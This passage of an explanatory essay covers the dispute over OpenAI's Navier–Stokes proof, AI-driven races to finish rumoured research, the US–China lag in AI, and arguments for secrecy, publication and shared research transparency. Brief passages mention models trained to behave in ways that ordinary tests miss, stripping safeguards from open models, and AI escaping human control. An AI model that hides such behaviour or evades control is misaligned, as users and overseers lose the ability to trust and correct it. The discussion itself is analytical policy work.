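Buckmaster described the contact very differently in a public statement on 8 September. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that he had put drafts of the work into Codex throughout the project. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. By his account, OpenAI sent its first prompt only after word of his work had reached the company, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, twice pushed to leave Alpöge off a paper because he worked at Anthropic. When Buckmaster said he would go public, the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?" But he also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he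 was not accusing anyone of anything.

Bubeck called the allegations false and inflammatory. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair published it, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but exclude most of the year's earlier drafts.

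The two sides also disagree about how similar the proofs are. OpenAI says they differ significantly, but Scientific American reported that Bubeck acknowledged the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, and that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Agents with access to the literature could have found the strategy there, which would be an innocent explanation for the similarity. Buckmaster was suspicious because so few people were using the approach.

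Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto who defended OpenAI, gave a third version of events. He said it was unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's prompts, but that the company had its AI follow a path based partly on rumours of a strategy that might work. In its own account, OpenAI mentions only a rumour that the problems had been solved.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI used Buckmaster's drafts, and OpenAI categorically denies using them during the crucial weeks. Both sides agree, however, that a rumour about unpublished work prompted OpenAI's effort. In the model's terms, almost nothing had leaked from Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI could still overtake them because its agents made such good use of what was already public.

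### What a rumour is worth

A rumour that someone has solved a problem can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics, because a lab can learn from it where to search. Suppose that an attempt costs $15 million and that success would bring the lab publicity worth $100 million. If the lab thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the attempt would return $5 million on average, which is less than it costs. If a rumour raises the lab's estimate to 40%, the average return is $40 million, and the attempt is worth making.

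The cost in this example is realistic. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison (2026), a software developer, reached the same figure in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* by pricing the agents' total output at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. That total covers all the problems OpenAI tried, and Navier–Stokes accounted for about 43% of it, or $6.5 million. Willison compares the episode to computer security, where attackers can now set AI agents to find an unrepaired flaw in a program after hearing only that it exists.

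In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Tao warned more broadly that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it before the original project has reached its potential. Researchers may therefore have good reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science and do the field lasting damage. Tao had already compared good open problems to a resource that AI companies are mining faster than mathematicians can replace it. He suggested that mathematicians might have to declare some classes of problem off-limits to automated solvers.

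A completed proof still adds to knowledge. Mathematicians now have an answer to a question that was open for about 90 years, and anyone can study how the fluid breaks down. The European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone despite its worries about credit and access. Competition can also get results published sooner, and Buckmaster and Alpöge published earlier than they had intended.

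But their haste hurt the Euler paper, which Buckmaster called "AI slop" when he apologised for its state. A badly written proof is harder for people to learn from, even when Lean has checked every step. OpenAI's agents also exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and a proof of about 100 pages cannot record most of what they tried. If human mathematicians had taken another twenty years, they might have developed methods that were useful elsewhere, or they might have made no progress. The reply is right about the value of this proof, but Tao's warning is mainly about whether the researchers on the next project will tell anyone about it.

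Suppose a mathematician has a 40% chance of finishing a project alone, and a 60% chance with suggestions from colleagues. If a rival who hears about the project has a 5% chance of finishing it first, sharing raises the mathematician's chance of finishing first from 40% to 57%. If AI raises the rival's chance to 50%, sharing lowers the mathematician's chance to 30%. Keeping quiet is better whenever the rival's chance exceeds one in three.

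This problem affects finished results much less, because academics get credit for publishing them. A race may even make people publish them faster. Researchers are likely to stop sharing unfinished work first, including early ideas, open questions and partial results. The number of published papers might therefore stay the same while T, the useful knowledge that labs get from public science, shrinks. Losing access to unfinished work would also be awkward for the labs, because they still rely on people to choose many of their research problems.

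Researchers who share data face a similar risk. Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, worries that AI could collect and recombine open data faster than the people who created it can publish their own analyses. Strasser raises this concern after many years of working in open science as a funder, adviser and builder of tools.

Labs could reduce the risk by agreeing not to race people whose unfinished work they hear about, or by giving them time to publish. OpenAI's offer of a joint release was a step in that direction, but it came only after its agents had finished, and an offer that late does little to reassure someone deciding whether to mention an idea at a conference.

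### Outsiders' own ability to use research

Outsiders have an absorptive capacity too, and it increasingly depends on which AI systems they can use. The best systems belong to companies that may be competing with these outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the central issue as whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished discoveries. That depends partly on contracts that few people read closely. Live Science could not find out whether Buckmaster had used Codex as an individual or under a business agreement, which may have determined whether OpenAI could train on his drafts.

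Researchers can keep their drafts private by running an open-weight model on a local machine. Fernando Pérez, a researcher at Berkeley whom Strasser quotes, argues that scientists who do this no longer have to rely on a company's promises about their data. They need suitable hardware and the skill to set up the model, and they usually have to accept a weaker one. Strasser admits that it will be hard to persuade anyone used to Claude Opus 5.5 to switch. A researcher who chooses privacy may also be beaten to a result by someone who does not.

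The gap is wider for unreleased models. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was internal to OpenAI, which the European Mathematical Society called a "major problem" for open science. Even if OpenAI had released it, few mathematics departments could spend $6.5 million on one proof. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that within a few months people could have got the same result cheaply on ordinary computers. If he is right, outsiders will soon be able to do such work, but the labs will already have solved the most famous problems.

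Labs can also choose which outsiders to help. By Buckmaster's account, when he wrote to OpenAI on 3 September, a mathematician there offered him computing power and said that details of his work would help them avoid competing. Hicks described companies publishing papers in exchange for a place in scientific conversation. An AI lab can instead offer scarce computing power and access to unreleased models privately to the few people whose ideas it wants, without publishing anything.

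## Leading countries, following countries and open research

A country can gain from a lab's publications in ways the lab does not. Other domestic firms and universities can build on a published method, and companies that do no AI research may get cheaper tools. The lab may therefore keep a method secret even when its country would gain from publication.

Suppose that publishing a method costs a lab $60 million in profit, of which $40 million goes to domestic competitors and $20 million to foreign ones. Suppose also that the method lets other domestic firms and universities do work worth $50 million. The lab is $60 million worse off, but the country is $30 million better off, because it gains the $50 million of work and loses only the $20 million that goes abroad.

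Automation can increase the costs and benefits of publishing. If AI lets foreign competitors take three times as much, the country loses $10 million by publishing. But if AI also triples the value of the domestic work, the country gains $90 million. These sums are invented, and they leave out military power, which is a major worry for people who want the leading labs to keep their research secret.

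### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted labs to protect their models' weights and their algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods behind those models.

His argument starts from an estimate that better algorithms contribute about as much to AI progress as more computing power. While labs published their algorithms, anyone with enough money could build a fairly good model. Once they stopped, he expected the gap between countries to widen. He thought American labs could be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept their secrets, and that this lead might be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

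Automated research strengthens the argument. Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just as such systems began to improve themselves rapidly. Even a country far behind could then automate its own research, and the American lead would disappear. He also valued the lead for safety, since a country a year or two ahead has time to fix a dangerous system, while one only a month or two ahead may not dare to stop.

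Aschenbrenner was writing mainly about spies, but a published paper gives every foreign lab information that a spy would otherwise have to steal. In one of his historical examples, from 1940, Leo Szilard pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite and turned instead to heavy water, which was very scarce. The German programme had many other problems, so it is hard to know how much difference publication would have made.

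Labs may also guard their secrets less carefully than their country would like. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for better security falls behind its domestic competitors, but the country is better off if every lab does the same. A country may therefore want its labs to share more with one another, and less with foreigners, than the labs would choose to.

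### How far behind China is

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a lead measured in years has not come true, at least for released models. The best open-weight models now come from China. In October 2025 they trailed the frontier by about three months on average, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI later estimated the average lag since January 2026 at four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

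The lag is longer in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute had found a lag of four to seven months. In November, the writer Dan Wang put American labs' overall lead over Chinese labs at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The true gap may be larger, because American labs delay releasing their strongest models.

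A lead of a few months may still matter a great deal if research speeds up. Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms made the same computing power go about three times further each year. At that rate, a country whose methods are four to nine months out of date gets 1.5 to 2.4 times less out of each chip, well short of his tenfold figure. But if algorithms improved three times as fast, the same delay would create a 3- to 13-fold gap. Automation could therefore make his estimate correct, unless followers also sped up and shortened the delay.

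The short lag does not show that secrets are unimportant, because Chinese labs have had other ways to learn from American ones. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In July 2026 a White House official said that the Chinese lab Moonshot may have run a covert platform to do this on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). A lab that sells access to its models is exposed to distillation whether or not it publishes papers.

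Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American research secrets matter less than chips. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He regards this as a multiyear lead, whereas he puts the American lead in research at only a few months. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and he thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Even if China learned every American method, the United States could still run far more AI researchers and far more AI workers in the rest of its economy.

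But Parrack also says the American lead is illusory if China can take much or all of it overnight by copying secrets, stealing weights or distilling models. He wants labs to slow down partly to give them time to improve their security. His figures weaken the claim that secrets are decisive, but they are not evidence that giving secrets away would be harmless.

### When faster copying makes publication more costly

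A country with capable AI researchers can use a foreign lab's published method sooner. This makes publishing more harmful to the leading country only if AI is much more useful to followers for copying than for making their own discoveries.

Suppose that before AI sped up research, a follower needed 24 months to discover a method itself and six months to get it working from a paper, so publication saved it 18 months. If AI cuts copying to one month but discovery only to 12, publication saves 11 months. In a field that moves twice as fast, those 11 months are equivalent to 22 at the old pace, so the leader loses slightly more of its lead by publishing than it did before. But if AI speeds up discovery as much as copying, discovery takes four months and publication saves only three, equivalent to six at the old pace.

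The evidence points towards the first case, because AI systems have been better at carrying out known methods than at coming up with original ones. Publishing a method therefore probably hurts the leader more than it used to. The difference is small in this example, however, and the harm would shrink if AI became as good at discovery as at copying.

### National advantage through wide use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, across many industries than from dominating the industry that produces it. Germany led the world in chemistry around 1900, but the United States became the stronger economy. Ding attributes this to America's large supply of mechanical engineers, who spread new manufacturing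 methods widely. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but did not spread computing through its economy as well as the United States did.

On this view, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than how many hospitals, factories and small firms use AI well. Openness can help spread both the technology and the skills, since companies can adapt an open-weight model to their own needs and students can learn from papers and code. Bostrom argues that even if openness slightly slowed the invention of new techniques, people could still be better off because existing ones would spread faster and cost less.

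However, Ding's argument does not require a country's labs to publish, because a closed model can spread widely if it is cheap, and a country can also adopt models published abroad. The changes in his examples also took decades. His argument is more relevant than Aschenbrenner's if progress in automated research is slow to change national power, but not if it lets one country gain a decisive military advantage within a year or two, because wide use will then come too late to matter. The disagreement about openness is therefore partly about how quickly automated research will take off.

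### Chinese models in American companies

China has used openness mainly to get its models adopted. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and charge much less for their best products than foreign competitors do. Users then adapt the models, which leads to improvements and further adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

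Many of the users are American. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation of companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The investigation found that American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier in performance. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Airbnb runs the models on American infrastructure.

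The chairs compare this with the spread of Huawei telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. An AI model can be harder to trace than equipment because developers can rename it and build it into other products. The chairs also argue that the cheap terms may not last. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

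The comparison is limited because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer closes its later ones. The risk of losing access therefore applies mostly to future models. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer either, according to Bot Mutiny. On Ding's view, the United States has gained from this arrangement, since its companies use AI more widely at Chinese developers' expense. Security is a separate risk, because a foreign developer could have trained a model to behave in ways that ordinary tests miss.

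*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs' twelve recommendations include an initiative to build American open-weight models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that a bill to promote American open-source models was already advancing. These proposals respond to a gap between company and national interests, because the leading American labs can earn more by selling access to closed models even if the country would benefit from an open one.

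A government can close that gap by paying for openness. The House Homeland Security Committee says China does so through state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power, which help its developers sustain heavy losses. The popularity of Chinese open models therefore does not show that an unsubsidised company would profit from openness.

### Whether the follower gains more

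A country with fewer chips usually learns more from shared research than the leader does, because the leader has more to share. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power, so a country with nine times as much would make discoveries about three times as fast. Suppose the leader makes 30 useful discoveries in a year and the follower makes 10, of which five repeat the leader's. If both publish, each ends up with 35, which is about 17% more for the leader and 250% more for the follower.

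If only the follower publishes, the leader still has 35 discoveries while the follower has 10. The United States is in roughly this position when its labs keep their methods secret but read DeepSeek's paper on GRPO. The follower has a reason to keep publishing, because the leader already knows most of the follower's results and open models win users abroad. That reason weakens as the follower catches up and has more discoveries worth keeping secret.

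The follower also learns which experiments it can skip. In Greenblatt's formula, if the two countries have equal research labour but one has nine times as much research compute, an extra unit of compute adds about 3.3 times as much progress in the country with less. A published result that replaces an experiment needing a lot of compute is therefore especially useful there. Automation shrinks this advantage, because AI researchers also run on chips, so the country with fewer chips would also have less research labour.

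Knowing the same methods does not make the two countries equal. The leader can train larger models with them and serve more customers.

China has a severe shortage of computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They concluded that its chips matched about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's own chip production will not close the gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

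Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud", 2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. That is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger data centre. The article forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

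That forecast came out before the US tightened its rules. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers have needed a US licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such data centres entirely. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If the restrictions hold, published American research would become more useful to Chinese labs because they would have fewer chips for their own experiments, but the shortage would also limit their ability to use that research.

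### If every domestic lab published at once

The argument so far considers one lab's decision in isolation from its competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models what would happen if all the frontier labs in a country published their findings immediately. Gan finds that they would slow down, because none could get ahead by going faster.

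In the model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research and so raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's value. Let V be the reduction in that risk from one more month of delay. Competing labs settle at the speed where

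V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so a lab will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the risk by about 8.3 percentage points on the model's scale of cumulative hazard.

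If a common rule set the pace for all the labs, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least r, or 0.25%. Competing labs require a much higher V because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which multiplies r by three. Each also hopes to take the prize from the others, which adds the second term.

Immediate publication removes both reasons. Every finding reaches all the labs at once, so no lab can improve its odds, and the second term disappears. The labs also share one frontier, so one lab's research changes everyone's progress and danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the whole danger against the whole benefit, and the condition becomes V = r, as under a common rule.

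Gan's main example covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing labs use half of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the coordinated pace, they use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, take 69 months and have a 6% chance of catastrophe.

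These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*. Coordination reduces a starting risk of 25% to 3.8%. The result also depends on safety research making later systems safer, because otherwise the labs would have no reason to slow down. Anyone who thinks the danger is small could read this result as an argument against openness, because the labs would almost stop doing capability research.

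Bostrom worried that openness might have the opposite effect by bringing competitors closer together, so that none could adopt a safety measure that caused delay without falling behind. The two arguments assume different degrees of openness. Labs that publish late or hold some findings back may be close together but still able to win by moving faster, whereas Gan assumes labs are so open that none can get ahead.

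Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this ideal, and that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A foreign lab could read everything, publish nothing and add its own private discoveries, which would give domestic labs a reason to speed up again. Gan therefore says that publication among domestic labs would require restricting foreign access. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce when thousands of people at several companies could read the findings, and it would mean that publication was no longer open.

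### Arrangements between open and closed

A country can choose an arrangement between full publication and complete secrecy. The main options differ in which benefits they keep and in what they give a foreign rival.

| Arrangement | Main benefits it keeps | Main benefits it loses | What a foreign rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Checking, teaching and recruiting | Quick help from outsiders | Methods it may already have found |
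| Sharing among domestic or allied labs | Exchange of ideas between members | Newcomers and uninvited critics | Whatever leaks |
| Open weights without methods | Wide use and tests of the model | Checking of most research claims | A working model |
| Research transparency with China | Ideas, checking and training | The lab's commercial secrets | Nearly everything except weights |

Delayed publication works best if the delay is about as long as the rival's lag. If China would find a method within six months anyway, publishing it after six months helps China little, and students and critics can still learn from it. But domestic universities have to wait just as long, so the country loses some of the spillovers it wanted. A delay also does not stop labs from racing one another. With Gan's value for κ, a six-month head start still improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 57%.

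Members of a group of selected labs can share research without that wait. But somebody has to choose the members in advance, and most of the extra work on DuPont's mice came from researchers nobody would have known to invite. Strict nationality rules could also exclude useful people because, as Wang notes, many researchers in American labs come from China. Competition law is another obstacle. Gan observes that even meetings between AI companies to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

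Open weights are the cheapest way to get the wide use that Ding values, but automation could affect this arrangement more than any other. Once a model can do AI research, publishing its weights gives a rival a research workforce limited only by the chips available to run it, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner feared from theft.

Open weights also make misuse easier. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open Zhipu model with a few thousand dollars of computing power. A lab could reduce both problems by waiting to release a model until rivals have built something comparable.

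### Research transparency with China

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, goes much further. It proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to cut corners on safety to keep up. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, described the plan's first two principles: the countries should gain time by avoiding a sudden explosion in AI capability, and competing projects should stop hoarding their secrets.

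Such a deal needs enough transparency for each side to verify that the other is complying. The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers several ways to provide it but prefers "total research transparency", under which outsiders could see almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that anyone could see what an AI researcher sees and run any experiment a researcher can run. Model weights would stay secure, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private.

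Cotra thinks this would make AI much easier to govern. For a METR report in May 2026, she and her colleagues had to explain in advance why each question for the companies was relevant to the risk of AI escaping human control. They could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the answers, and new considerations came up once more people could join the discussion. Under Plan A, outsiders could look for problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at competing companies, who have the most relevant expertise, could also report violations as they happened.

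Cotra says the plan would practically wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors instead.

How much the United States would give up by sharing research depends on what its lead consists of. If Parrack is right that its main advantage is computing power, it would lose a few months of progress but still have nine times as many chips. Plan A also deals with the problem that Gan left out, because it includes the foreign rival in the agreement. But a secret project in either country could use everything the others published while hiding its own work. Neither government could keep published ideas from reaching such a project, so both would have to be able to find hidden data centres.

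*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, welcomes the plan's proposed openness, arguing that people cannot understand what is happening in AI without reproducible science. But it objects that the plan explains in detail how the American and Chinese governments would see each other's computing power, but not how they would decide what to do with the information. If officials from the two countries looked at the same experiment and disagreed about whether it was dangerous, the plan would have no procedure for resolving the disagreement.
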